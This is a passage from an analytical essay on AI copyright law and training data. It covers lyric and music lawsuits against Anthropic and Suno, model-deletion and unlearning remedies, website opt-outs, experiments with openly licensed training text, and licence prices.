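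Unlearning may offer a way to estimate how much a model's outputs draw on each training song, which nobody can count the way a collecting society counts radio plays. *Large-Scale Training Data Attribution for Music Generative Models via Unlearning* (Choi, Koo and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from Sony AI, a research company in the same group as Sony Music. The direct way to find out whether a training song influenced an output is to retrain the model without that song and see what changes, but this would take a new model for every song in the collection. The Sony researchers instead adjust the model so that it partly unlearns a song it has generated, then measure how much worse it has become at predicting each song in the training data. The songs whose predictions worsen most are presumably the ones the output drew on.

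They applied this to a text-to-music model with a large training set, checked whether the results stayed consistent across various settings, and compared them with a simpler method that ranks songs by how similar they sound. They concluded that the approach can work for music. The rankings are still hard to verify, because the only direct check is to retrain the model, which the method is meant to avoid.

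It may also be too expensive to run on every generated song. Suno earns about $12.50 a month from each subscriber. Suppose, with invented figures, that a subscriber makes 50 songs a month and rights holders receive a fifth of the revenue. They then receive five cents for each generated song. If checking one training song costs a thousandth of a cent, checking a million of them for each generated song costs $10, or 200 times what rights holders receive for it. Suno could instead analyse a random sample of 10,000 generated songs a month and divide the whole pool of rights holders' money in the proportions found in the sample, as collecting societies do with sampled performances. That would cost $100,000 a month, or 2% of a $5 million monthly pool.

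Sampling would pay the owners of widely used recordings fairly well but miss many obscure recordings. The payments would also depend on settings that somebody has to choose. A small change in those settings could move money from one label to another, so Universal would probably not want Sony to choose them.

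## Court and regulator orders to take material out of a model

Suno gave up its old models under a private settlement. Courts and regulators can also order a developer to keep material from users, remove it from the model's weights or destroy the whole model. These orders differ greatly in cost, and a developer that obeys one may still owe damages for copying the material.

### Song lyrics and Anthropic's guardrails

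The music publishers Universal, Concord and ABKCO sued Anthropic in October 2023 because Claude reproduced their lyrics on request. They asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is under way. It would have required Anthropic to keep blocking the lyrics and stop training new models on them.

The two sides settled the question of blocking in an agreement that Judge Eumi Lee approved in January 2025. Anthropic promised to keep its guardrails, the parties' term for output filters and similar measures, and to apply them to new models. If the publishers found lyrics getting through, they could notify Anthropic, which had to investigate and reply. Anthropic gave up very little, since it already had the guardrails. In March Judge Lee refused to ban training on the lyrics, partly because money could make up for any licence fees the publishers lost.

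In March 2026 the publishers asked Judge Lee to rule, without a trial, that Anthropic had infringed copyright in the lyrics to 499 songs. According to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026), the publishers object to exact lyrics, distorted versions and newly written lyrics that could replace the originals. A filter can catch exact lyrics and perhaps close variations, but it can't do much about new lyrics unless it stops Claude from writing songs.

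Anthropic replied that training was fair use, that a user who asks for a lyric is responsible for the copy, and that the publishers' own agents had prompted many of the examples. PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026) reports that Anthropic also quoted Universal, which told investors that month that it saw "no indication that AI royalty dilution is a material issue".

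The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic needed the lyrics. Anthropic says that a general-purpose model required essentially all the public text on the internet, and that lyrics were a tiny fraction of hundreds of billions of words (PayAuthors, *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text*, 2026). The publishers answer that a company with no particular need for their lyrics had no justification for copying them (PayAuthors, *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics*, 2026). They rely on the Supreme Court's 2023 *Warhol* decision, which focuses on the purpose of each particular use.

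Anthropic is in effect saying that V in the first section's rule, the value lost by leaving the lyrics out, is close to zero. If the 499 lyrics average 300 words and Anthropic gathered 300 billion words, the lyrics made up about one word in two million. The cost of filtering, F, is harder to judge. Software could find most copies of the 499 songs by matching the text if it had a list of them, but Anthropic had no such list before the lawsuit, and finding every copyrighted lyric on the web would have been a much bigger job. Anthropic's argument is therefore weaker for any song that a publisher has already identified.

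Both sides also use the guardrails as evidence. Anthropic says it has long had guardrails and calls its current ones "extremely effective". The publishers say it added copyright guardrails only after they sued. They also argue that Anthropic's ability to block lyrics proves it controls what Claude produces, which would make Anthropic itself an infringer, along with its users. If Lee agrees, a developer would take on some legal responsibility by building a filter, although leaving the lyrics unblocked would surely be riskier.

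At a hearing on October 21, 2026, Lee seemed open to the view that training on lyrics was fair use. Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reports that she thought the same might be true of "mash-up" lyrics produced by AI. Nine days later she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the categories of output, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. She did not rule at either hearing.

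### The later lyrics suits

At the maximum of $150,000 a song, Anthropic would owe about $75 million for the 499 songs. The publishers learned from *Bartz* that Anthropic had used BitTorrent and tried to add claims about it, but the court refused, according to PayAuthors' *Judge denies music publishers' request to add BitTorrent claims* (2026). In January 2026 the publishers filed a second suit, over pirated books of lyrics and sheet music. This suit covers 20,517 works, for which the maximum would be $3.1 billion. It also names Dario Amodei and Ben Mann, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers file a second suit against Anthropic* (2026).

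On November 4, 2026, a judge dismissed claims against Anthropic and its CEO, Dario Amodei, in the music publishers' suit but let the publishers amend their complaint, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*. Neither defendant had asked the court to end the whole case. PayAuthors' *Dario Amodei asks the court to dismiss the music publishers' direct torrenting* (2026) explains that Anthropic challenged the claim over outputs, but not the claim over its BitTorrent downloads, because the complaint gave no example of Claude reproducing any of the 20,517 works. Amodei argued that the complaint contained no facts showing that he had personally copied anything.

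The music company BMG has a similar problem in its lawsuit. All six of its examples of copied lyrics date from 2023, and BMG itself says later models have stronger guardrails. Anthropic has asked Lee to dismiss the claim over outputs from models released since the first publishers' suit, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks the court to dismiss BMG's lyrics-output claim* (2026). It has not asked her to dismiss BMG's claims over copying for training, perhaps because it plans to argue fair use later. Law360's *Sony, Warner Music Sue Anthropic Over 'Brazen' IP Theft* describes another suit, over scraped lyrics and printed music that Anthropic allegedly scanned.

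A good filter therefore makes it hard for new plaintiffs to find examples of copied outputs, but it doesn't help Anthropic defend against claims about how it got the lyrics.

### Songs stored in the weights

In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court I agreed with GEMA, a German collecting society, that a model's weights can contain copies of songs the model has memorised. The case against OpenAI concerned the lyrics to nine German songs, which its models had repeated after simple prompts. OpenAI has appealed.

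The same court ruled against Suno on July 31, 2026, over the music of six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Big in Japan". Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* reports that Suno accepted it had trained on the songs and had taken them from YouTube. GEMA's staff gave Suno's v3.5 and v4 models the title, lyrics and style of each song, but no instructions about melody or harmony. They repeated each prompt and kept the outputs that sounded most like the originals. "Atemlos durch die Nacht" took 176 attempts, "Big in Japan" took 124, and the others took between four and 14, according to PPC Land.

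Suno argued that its weights contain only general patterns and that GEMA had steered the models towards the originals. The judges compared the music without an outside expert and decided that the matches were too long and complex to be chance. In their view, a model can contain a copy without containing a sound file, and they compared this to MP3 compression.

One match in 176 attempts suggests that few ordinary users will hear the song. The match is better evidence that the song is in the model, because a long melody is unlikely to match by accident even in 176 tries. But GEMA supplied the lyrics, and their rhythm limits which melodies fit, so some resemblance might arise without memorisation. The court rejected one of GEMA's claims, reasoning from the 176 attempts that users could not get the song whenever they chose, but it upheld the claim over copies inside the model.

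EU law lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works to analyse text and data, unless the owner has opted out. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* reports that the court applied this exception to converting recordings into a form that software can read, because this only prepares them for analysis, but not to memorising them, because the model then keeps the songs themselves. Suno could not have used the exception anyway, since it had bypassed YouTube's rolling cipher to get the recordings.

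The court ordered Suno to stop using the six songs for training in the United States and to stop storing them in its model. Suno must also stop offering that model in Germany and stop distributing adaptations of the songs. Each future breach carries a fine of up to €250,000 or up to six months' detention. The judges applied the *eBay* test for injunctions, which comes from US patent law, and still granted these bans. Suno must also disclose its revenue from the infringements since July 2023 and pay damages for three of the songs and the chorus of a fourth. The court has not yet set the amount of damages.

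The judgment is not final and Suno can appeal, but GEMA can enforce each ban in the meantime by putting up €150,000 as security. Suno retired its old models 40 days after the ruling for other reasons, so the order to stop storing the songs probably cost it little.

### London and Luxembourg

A week before GEMA won against OpenAI, the High Court in London decided that Stable Diffusion, an image model made by Stability AI, does not store copies of its training pictures. The photo agency Getty Images had dropped its claim over training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain, and its claim over outputs after Stability blocked the prompts in question. Getty still argued that the model was itself an infringing copy, which Stability had imported. The judge rejected this argument because the weights contained no copies. Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) gives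 November 10, 2026 as the date for Getty's appeal.

The London and Munich courts could both be right about the models they considered. A model may memorise a famous song that appears many times in its training data while retaining nothing recognisable of most photographs. Simmons & Simmons expect results to depend on the model and how it generates its outputs, which makes expert evidence critical. After *Getty*, a rights holder still has a harder case in London than in Munich, at least until the appeal courts rule.

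The Court of Justice of the European Union could settle the question for Germany in *Like Company v. Google*, its first case on generative AI. A Hungarian publisher complains that Google used its news articles to train Gemini and that the chatbot reproduced them. On November 3, 2026, an advocate general, whose advice does not bind the court, recommended leaving the questions about training unanswered. The reasons given were that nothing shows that Gemini trained on these articles, and that the publishers' right covers "online use" of articles, which does not include training (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026).

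In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), Szpunar discusses training anyway and treats it as involving copies of protected works, but he stresses that some of these views are provisional. If the EU Court of Justice follows his recommendation, the German appeal courts will have to decide about memorised songs without a binding answer from it.

The opinion's main advice is about Gemini looking up articles on the web while answering a question, which Szpunar thinks can infringe publishers' rights in some circumstances. Obeying an order to stop would cost Google little, because each article is a separate page that its software can skip, much as LexisNexis could drop a freelance article from its database.

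### What it would cost to obey the Munich order

| Response | Main cost | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Output filter | checking every answer | the song is still in the weights |
| Unlearning | further training and many tests | the song may reappear |
| Retraining | a new training run and months of delay | unnoticed copies in the new data |
| Leaving Germany | German sales | the ban on training in the US |
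| Licence | payments to GEMA | other owners' claims |

An output filter would stop users from hearing the six songs but would leave them in the weights, which is what the court objected to. The kind of filter that helped Anthropic before Judge Alsup would not be enough in Munich. It could still make a future case harder to bring, because the court inferred that Suno's models had memorised the songs from what they produced, and an outsider who never gets a matching output will struggle to show memorisation.

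Unlearning would be much easier here than for the labels' claims against Suno, because the target is six songs instead of millions of recordings. The developer would still have to check the result. If an altered model produces a recognisable version of a song once in 1,000 attempts, someone who tries 176 times has a 16% chance of getting one, and someone who tries 5,000 times almost certainly will. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, the developer needs about 3,000 attempts on each song without a match, and the result would hold only for the kinds of prompt it tried. Testing all six songs would mean generating about 18,000 outputs, which a company like Suno can afford.

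Retraining a model to comply with an order that applies in only one country makes little sense. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model cost $490 million to train, will be replaced in a year and earns its developer $200 million a year in Germany. The developer would rather leave Germany for that year, losing $200 million, than retrain. GEMA therefore could not use an order limited to Germany to demand more than $200 million for continued use, and cheap unlearning would lower that limit much further.

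The ban on training in the United States would remove this limit if GEMA could enforce it there. GEMA would probably need help from an American court, which might refuse if it considered the training fair use. Leaving Germany is also less useful for an open-weight model such as Stable Diffusion, which people there have already downloaded.

GEMA would rather sell licences. In September 2024 it proposed that AI companies pay 30% of their net income from generating music. A developer with $15 million of such income in Germany would pay $4.5 million a year, so staying there would be worthwhile if its other costs in the country were below $10.5 million. Just over a week before the Suno ruling, GEMA also launched PLAI, a licensed collection of about 178,000 sound files. The collection helps a developer build its next model but doesn't affect songs already in the current one.

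The developer could also ignore the order. If the court imposed the maximum fine once a month, Suno would pay €3 million a year, about 1% of its revenue. But a court can fine each breach separately, and few executives would risk detention over six songs.

### Deleting whole models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has required companies to delete models built with data they should not have collected or used. Most of these orders came from settlements.

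| Company | Year | Conduct the FTC alleged | What the company had to delete | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, a photo app | 2021 | misled users about face recognition and kept photos from closed accounts | face recognition models built with users' photos | none |
| WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its Kurbo app | 2022 | collected children's data without parents' permission | algorithms built with that data | $1.5 million |
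| Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company | 2023 | let staff view customers' private videos | models built with videos it had reviewed unlawfully | $5.8 million |
| Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain | 2023 | used face recognition that wrongly flagged shoppers as thieves | photos, and models built with them | none |

Deleting a whole model is a severe penalty because the company also loses what it built with data it had a right to use. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model is worth $500 million, including $10 million from improperly collected data. If the company sees a 5% chance that a regulator will make it delete the model, its expected loss is $25 million, more than the data is worth, so it leaves the data out. If the regulator would remove only the $10 million in value that the data added, the expected loss is $500,000 and the company uses the data.

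A company loses less if it can rebuild the model. If it can retrain a model worth $500 million for $200 million, it loses the $200 million plus the sales it misses in the meantime. A company with a clean successor nearly ready, as Suno had in the summer of 2026, would lose even less.

All four orders applied to models that were small compared with today's chatbots. Everalbum had already closed its app, and Kurbo was a minor part of WW. Ring belongs to one of the world's largest companies, but the order covered only models derived from certain videos. Such companies can settle without losing their main business. The owner of a leading chatbot would have a strong reason to fight an order for years, and a judge would have to consider the millions of customers who depend on the chatbot. If the company in the example thinks these difficulties reduce the chance of an order from 5% to 1%, its expected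 loss falls to $5 million and it uses the data after all.

US copyright law gives judges a similar power. At the end of a case, a court may order the destruction of infringing copies and of the articles used to make them, such as printing plates. A plaintiff could argue that a model's weights are either of these. The New York Times asked for the destruction of OpenAI's models in its December 2023 complaint. But the statute uses the word "may", as it does for injunctions, so a judge can choose a milder remedy. A judge who can order a filter and damages has little reason to destroy a model when only a tiny part of its training data infringed. The case for destruction is stronger if most of the training data came from infringing copies.

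### Requests from individuals

Under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, people can ask a company to erase their personal data. The company normally has a month to respond and can take two more if the request is complex. GPT-4.5's final training run took at least three months, so a developer couldn't meet the normal deadline by retraining a model of that size. It also wouldn't spend hundreds of millions of dollars to remove one person's data. It can delete the data from its training files and use a filter or unlearning until it releases the next model.

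A filter can block more than the disputed material. In April 2024, the privacy group noyb filed a complaint against OpenAI because ChatGPT kept giving the wrong birth date for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could block it only by also blocking other information about the person.

Regulators disagree about whether a model's weights contain personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that the weights of a language model contain none. On that view, people can demand erasure from the training files but not from the model. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which represents the national authorities, said instead that a model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data from it. An authority can order a developer that trained a model unlawfully to erase part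 of the dataset or, if that is impossible and the penalty is proportionate, the model itself.

Under the board's opinion, unlearning could also have a legal effect. If a developer makes an unlawfully trained model truly anonymous, data protection law no longer applies to its later use, though authorities can still penalise the developer for the original training. But it is hard to prove that the data cannot be recovered, and approximate unlearning can't guarantee it.

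### Does removal cancel the debt?

The first section's rule assumes that the developer owes damages for past use, D, whatever it does next. Copyright law mostly supports this, because changing the weights does not undo the earlier copying. Publishers still had to pay for past use after the Times deleted its freelance articles, and WW paid a penalty and also deleted its algorithms.

But removing material quickly can reduce damages that grow with use. Suppose, again with invented figures, that D is 40 for the original copying plus 5 for each month the model stays in service. After a year D is 100, as in the first section's example. A developer that unlearns the material after two months owes 50, and the total cost of a dispute falls from 132 to 82. Exclusion is then cheaper only if the chance of a dispute is above 0.26, compared with 0.16 before. German damages can work roughly like this, because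 courts may base them on a reasonable licence fee or on the infringer's profits. US statutory damages are set for each work and do not rise monthly, but quick removal could still help a US defendant argue that it did not infringe wilfully.

Removing material from a model does not necessarily prevent an injunction. German courts generally presume that someone who has infringed once may do so again, even after they stop. To overcome this presumption, the infringer usually has to sign a promise to pay a penalty for any repetition. A developer that made its model unlearn six songs but signed no such promise could still be ordered not to store them. In London, by contrast, Getty gave up its claim over outputs once Stability had blocked the prompts that produced them.

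The strongest objection to treating D as fixed is that a court may consider a model's outputs when deciding whether the training was lawful. Alsup's fair use ruling depended partly on no copied text having reached users. The Munich judges distinguished his ruling because Suno's models did reproduce the songs. They also accepted that preparing works for analysis can be legal in Europe. A developer that gets its data lawfully, respects opt-outs and prevents memorisation before release may therefore owe nothing. Making the same technical fix after a lawsuit does not undo the copies users have already received, which is why the publishers stress that Anthropic added its copyright guardrails only after they sued.

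## Training only on permitted text: lost quality and licence prices

Training only on permitted text reduces a developer's legal risk but means giving up text that rivals may be using. Several research groups have trained models with and without contested material to measure this loss, which is V in the first section's rule. A developer that would otherwise leave the material out should buy permission only when the licence price, L, is below F + V.

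### Opting out on the web

Website owners who refuse permission usually do so through robots.txt, a file listing the parts of a site that automated crawlers should not visit. *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a replacement, points out that the format dates from 1994 and that nothing enforces it. An owner can use it to allow or forbid a crawler but not to set a price. Between April 2023 and April 2024, the share of text in major training collections that was restricted for AI crawlers grew from almost nothing to more than 5%, and to more than a quarter for text from the most actively maintained sites.

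Evidence on whether crawlers follow websites' rules is mixed. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) cites a study in which crawlers run by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the web archive Common Crawl followed them. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) cites data suggesting that crawlers comply less as the rules get stricter, and that many seldom check the file that sets them out. Owners also can't opt out copies of their work that appear on other people's sites.

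Most website owners have expressed no clear view on AI. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* found that 64.1% of the robots.txt files in its sample contained only general rules for all crawlers. Sometimes the company hosting the site chooses the settings, which makes opt-outs harder to measure. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) examines this problem.

How much data a developer loses depends heavily on how it treats sites with no recorded preference. In *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), excluding the sites that had opted out removed about 2% of a collection of web pages with images. Keeping only sites that appeared in the team's database of robots.txt files would have removed about 96%.

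### What models lose when developers honour opt-outs

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, trained two models with 1.5 billion weights each on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. They filtered the text for one model by removing every site that blocked AI crawlers in January 2025, including pages collected before the site objected. This removed 8% of the collection. On ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on the filtered text averaged 42.8% and the other averaged 42.5%.

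The filtered model's small lead comes entirely from one test, Winogrande, which involves working out what a pronoun refers to. On the other nine tests it trails by 0.3 points. Either difference could easily be noise. Both models also scored about 20% on a test with five answer choices per question, which is what guessing would give. Models this small have learned too little for their scores to show much about what a large model would lose.

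The researchers then removed 1,158 news publishers, which cut the text by about another 4%. The average barely moved, at 42.6%, and the model did no worse on questions about politics or facts that change over time. One reason is that other sites republish the news. Filtering only reduced the share of documents that had a run of 50 words or word pieces in common with New York Times articles from 0.354% to 0.267%.

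Medicine was the main exception. Fan and colleagues took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens of filtered text and trained it on another 100 billion tokens, with or without pages from nine medical sites that had opted out. The medical pages raised its score on biomedical research questions from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on a test of health and science claims from 44.5% to 46.9%. Adding back the blocked news or science sites produced no consistent gain. But the only science test used school and introductory college material, so it couldn't detect a loss in more advanced work.

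The Swiss universities behind Apertus, a family of open language models, applied the same kind of filter at a much larger scale. According to *Apertus* (2025), they trained models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens. They checked the robots.txt files of up to two million sites and applied the January 2025 rules to pages collected since 2013, which removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the rest. To prevent memorisation, they also chose about 2% of the tokens at random and did not train the models to predict them. A developer worried about an order like the one in Munich might find this precaution worthwhile because it skips so few tokens.

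In October 2026 the team released Apertus 1.5, which it had trained further on text, images and audio. Before the final stages of training, the smaller model scored 62.9% on MMLU, a broad exam of school and professional subjects. Meta's older Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.7% and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B scored 76.7%. The larger Apertus scored 67.0%, while a Qwen model less than half its size scored 84.9%.

These comparisons can't isolate the effect of opt-outs, because nobody trained a second Apertus on the blocked sites. The developers also used different methods and amounts of computing power. Xu and colleagues suspect, for example, that the first 70-billion-weight Apertus adjusted its weights in steps that were too small. The two Apertus releases show that a public project can honour opt-outs and still produce a useful large model, but not what a leading company would lose by doing so.

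### Using only openly licensed text

Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, used a much stricter rule, keeping only text in the public domain or under a licence that lets anyone reuse it for any purpose. Their collection includes scientific papers, court opinions, patents, computer code, Wikipedia and old books. The licences took a lot of checking, because people often post others' work under a licence they had no right to grant. For ordinary web pages, the team reviewed the thousand largest sites by hand.

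The researchers who built the Comma dataset, a cleaned version of the Common Pile, trained identical models with 1.7 billion weights on 28 billion tokens from each of several collections. The model trained on Comma averaged 40.8% on benchmarks, while the one trained on FineWeb, a well-filtered collection of ordinary web pages, averaged 43.7%.

| Test | Comma | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|
| School and professional exams (MMLU) | 29.5% | 29.1% |
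| Science questions (ARC) | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| Common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA) | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| Everyday physical tasks (PIQA) | 65.8% | 73.4% |
| Finishing descriptions of everyday events (HellaSwag) | 39.9% | 48.2% |

Training only on permitted text weakens a model almost entirely in everyday knowledge. Scientists and governments often publish under open licences, but people who write about their hobbies, sports or home repairs seldom think about licensing. The gap would probably be noticeable in a general chatbot but might hardly matter in a research assistant.

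The team also trained two larger models, with 7 billion weights each. The first, trained on a trillion tokens, averaged 54.7% on eleven tests. Models of the same size trained on the same amount of unlicensed text averaged between 48.6% and 54.5%. The second, trained on two trillion tokens, scored 57.4%, between Meta's Llama 2 at 55.8% and DeepSeek's model at 58.8%. But the comparison models date from 2023 and 2024, and developers have since become better at selecting web text, so the smaller test against FineWeb is the fairer comparison.

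Openly licensed text is also scarce. After cleaning, the Common Pile held about 1,840 gigabytes, or roughly 460 billion tokens, and 36% of that was patents. Kandpal and colleagues repeated their better sources up to six times to reach a trillion tokens, and repeated some of them 16 times to reach two trillion. Alibaba trained Qwen3 8B, which averaged 71.3% on the same tests, on 36 trillion tokens, about 78 times as many as the cleaned collection held. The opt-out experiment doesn't measure the effect of this scarcity either, because its two models trained on far less text than even the filtered collection held. V is therefore likely to be larger for a developer that uses nearly all the good text it can find.

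The supply of permitted text is growing, and about half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later. A developer might also combine permitted and contested text more safely. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) describes running a small model trained only on the Common Pile together with a stronger one trained on riskier material. At each word, the software limits how far the combined prediction can move from the small model's. This reduces the risk of copying a protected passage, but the stronger model's weights still hold whatever it memorised.

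### Norwegian books and newspapers

Norway's government wanted evidence for a scheme to pay authors, and the National Library had digital copies of almost every Norwegian book. In *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024) trained two models with 7 billion weights each, one without publishers' books and newspapers and one with them, used with the rights holders' consent. The model trained with the books and newspapers scored 6.73% higher on average across 28 tasks.

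Some of that gain may have come from other text. Only 26 billion of the larger collection's 42 billion extra words came from the books and newspapers. The rest was mostly foreign-language text that the team added to keep the balance between languages.

To compare types of material, the researchers gave the first model extra training on different parts of the collection.

| Material added | Average gain |
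|---|---|
| Newspapers | 6.37% |
| Nonfiction books | 3.22% |
| Nonfiction books and newspapers | 6.52% |
| Fiction | −1.40% |

These figures compare each model with the original, which received no extra training, so they probably overstate the value of the added text, though the ranking is more reliable. Fiction lowered the average, but it made the model's writing more varied, and none of the tests involved writing a story.

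When the team started from the weights of Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mostly on English, adding the books and newspapers made very little difference. Mistral 7B may already have been trained on similar text, or a model trained on enough text may gain little from more. Either way, the library's collection would be worth much less to a company that already has a good model than to one training a model from scratch.

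The project then faced a small hold-up problem when some rights holders, after seeing the results, demanded a new reading of the agreements covering their newspapers. The team could not release its models as planned. It removed about a billion words and trained new models, which performed about as well. The original training run had taken 50,000 hours of chip time, or about $100,000 at an illustrative $2 an hour, but few companies could retrain a leading model so easily.

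### How much are books worth?

Meta ran similar tests on its Llama models. In one, adding science, technology and fiction books raised the score on a reading test by 4.5%, while adding only fiction raised it by 6%. Fiction may therefore help in English even though it hurt in Norwegian, or the difference may come from the choice of test.

Vincent discusses a much smaller figure, from a statement that one book changed a model's benchmark scores by less than 0.06%, no more than noise. Both results can be right, because a single book rarely matters when a developer has millions, but removing all of them could do real damage. An author bargaining alone would therefore be offered almost nothing, even if authors as a group supply something valuable.

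Researchers have also studied Books3, the pirated collection that Anthropic downloaded in 2021. *Stacked from One* (2026) reports that language models predict text less well when Books3 is left out of their further training. *Cloze Encounters* tested commercial models on books inside and outside the collection by hiding a character's name in a passage and asking the model to supply it. According to Sag, in *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, the estimated gain from including a book was 21–23% for GPT models and 7–9% for Claude, Gemini and a large Llama. Sag objects that this is a very narrow definition of performance. Correctly naming a boy in a tree as Grover shows that a model has retained something from the book, but it is little evidence of whether the book improved the model at anything else.

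None of these tests measures V in dollars. A developer could estimate it from the cost of the extra computing needed to make up for the missing text. If 5% more computing closed the gap on a $490 million training run, V would be at most $24.5 million. More computing would not recover facts that appear only in the excluded text.

### What developers pay for permission

Companies rarely publish their licences in full. The sums below come from press reports and company statements in 2024 and 2025.

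| Payer | Material | Reported price | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | News Corp's newspapers | over $250 million, partly in credits | five years |
| Amazon | New York Times articles and recipes | $20–25 million a year | several years |
| Microsoft | some HarperCollins nonfiction | $5,000 a book | three years |
| Microsoft | Taylor & Francis's academic texts | $10 million at first, then further payments | to 2027 |
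| unnamed technology company | Wiley's academic books | $23 million | one payment |
| Google | Reddit posts | about $60 million a year | two to three years |

HarperCollins offered authors half of the $5,000. The full price is more than the $3,109 a book that Anthropic paid to settle past claims. But Microsoft made this deal before Judge Alsup's ruling, and a publisher now competing with $10 used copies would find it harder to get that price.

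At $5,000, an 80,000-word book costs about six cents a word. A trillion words at that price would cost $62.5 billion, so no developer could license most of its training text on such terms. Reddit charges far less. The site had about a billion posts and 16 billion comments at the end of 2023, so Google pays roughly a third of a cent a year for each post or comment, and none of that goes to the people who wrote them.

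The news prices are harder to interpret because the licences cover more than training: they also let OpenAI and Amazon show readers current articles or summaries of them. Fan and colleagues found that removing a thousand news publishers from the training data barely changes a model, so the developers are probably not paying mainly for old articles. News Corp can sell current reporting and a promise not to sue, even if its archive does little to improve a model.

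### Why small creators are left out

Meta considered licensing books but gave up. *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the case, says the company found licensing harder than it expected. The Atlantic's *The Unbelievable Scale of AI's Pirated-Books Problem* (2025) quotes messages in which Meta staff called one potential deal "unreasonably expensive" and complained that publishers took more than four weeks to deliver data. An engineering director also warned that licensing even one book would undermine the company's fair use defence.

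That warning suggests that a first licence costs a developer more than its price. A court deciding on fair use may ask whether copying harms a market for licences, and buying a licence helps to show that such a market exists. If the purchase raised the chance of losing a $1.5 billion case by one percentage point, it would add $15 million to the licence's expected cost. Buying another licence adds less risk for a developer that already has many.

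The cost of negotiating also favours large publishers. Suppose each deal takes $2,000 of lawyers' and engineers' time and each book adds $50 of value to a model. A publisher's 10,000 books would add $500,000, so the $2,000 hardly matters. A novelist with one book can't get a deal, because negotiating it would cost more than the book adds. Large publishers can also afford to sue, which gives developers another reason to pay them first.

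Licence fees could keep new developers out if courts required permission for everything. The News Corp, New York Times and Reddit deals together cost at least $130 million a year. Anthropic spends that much on computing and infrastructure in little more than a day, but a start-up with $50 million could not afford it. A fee based on revenue would be easier on newcomers. GEMA proposed that music generators pay 30% of their net income, so a company with a net income of $100,000 would pay $30,000, though a rate that high might discourage it from growing.

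A collecting society could also license small creators' work without thousands of separate negotiations. GEMA's licensed PLAI collection of about 178,000 sound files may be enough for a specialised music model, but Suno trained on tens of millions of recordings. PLAI is less than 1% the size of even a 20-million-recording collection. At an invented price of $10 a file, PLAI would cost $1.8 million, while 20 million recordings would cost $200 million, two-thirds of Suno's annual revenue.

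The society would still have to divide the money, and the Norwegian results show why that is difficult. Newspapers alone improved the model by 6.37%. Adding nonfiction books brought only another 0.15 points, because the two overlap. If the books come first, they add 3.22 points and the newspapers then add 3.30. One fair method, the Shapley value, averages each contribution over every possible order. Under this method, the newspapers would receive credit for about 4.8 points and the books for 1.7, or 74% and 26% of the money. Doing this for thousands of publishers would take far too many training runs, so a society would have to group them or rely on estimates.

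A collecting society that bargained for all rights holders would also raise licence prices, as the three record companies could have done by negotiating with Suno together. Higher prices would help creators, but the society might then need the same kind of regulation as ASCAP and BMI.

### Would creators stop producing?

Economists have long disagreed about how much protection creators need. Boldrin and Levine argued in *Against Intellectual Monopoly* (2008) that society would be better off without copyright, because creators can earn money in other ways and exclusive rights make it expensive to build on existing work. Training fits their argument in one respect, since copying a book into a dataset doesn't use the book up. Any licence price above zero will therefore prevent some uses that would have done more good than harm.

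In Gans's economic model (*Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, 2024), copyright protection is the better policy when a developer needs so few works that it can negotiate with their owners. When it needs too many for negotiation, the better policy depends on how much training harms the owners and how much their work improves the AI model. Gans finds that having a court decide on compensation afterwards can work better than giving owners either a full right to refuse or no right at all.

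*Generative AI and Copyright* (Yang and Zhang, 2024) examines the effects over time of letting developers use training data for free. If data is abundant, free use can benefit everyone, including creators who use AI tools. If developers depend on a steady supply of new work, it can leave creators and consumers worse off because people produce less. Free use might therefore suit old novels but not medical research or local news.

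Some evidence suggests that people share less of their work when it is used for AI training. Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues studied the free photo site Unsplash, which released 25,000 pictures for AI research in 2020, in *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (2024). Photographers whose pictures were in the release left the site at a higher rate than others and uploaded fewer new pictures, and professionals reacted most strongly. Since the site was free anyway, lost licence fees can't be the whole explanation.

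News publishers worry more about losing readers. In a Pew Research Center study of 900 American adults in March 2025, cited in *terms.txt*, people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when Google showed an AI summary and in 15% when it didn't. Pew doesn't claim that the summaries caused the difference, because Google may show them for questions that need less reading. Even if they did cause it, a training licence alone would not bring the readers back, since a model can summarise articles it looks up while answering.

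### Paying people to leave their data in

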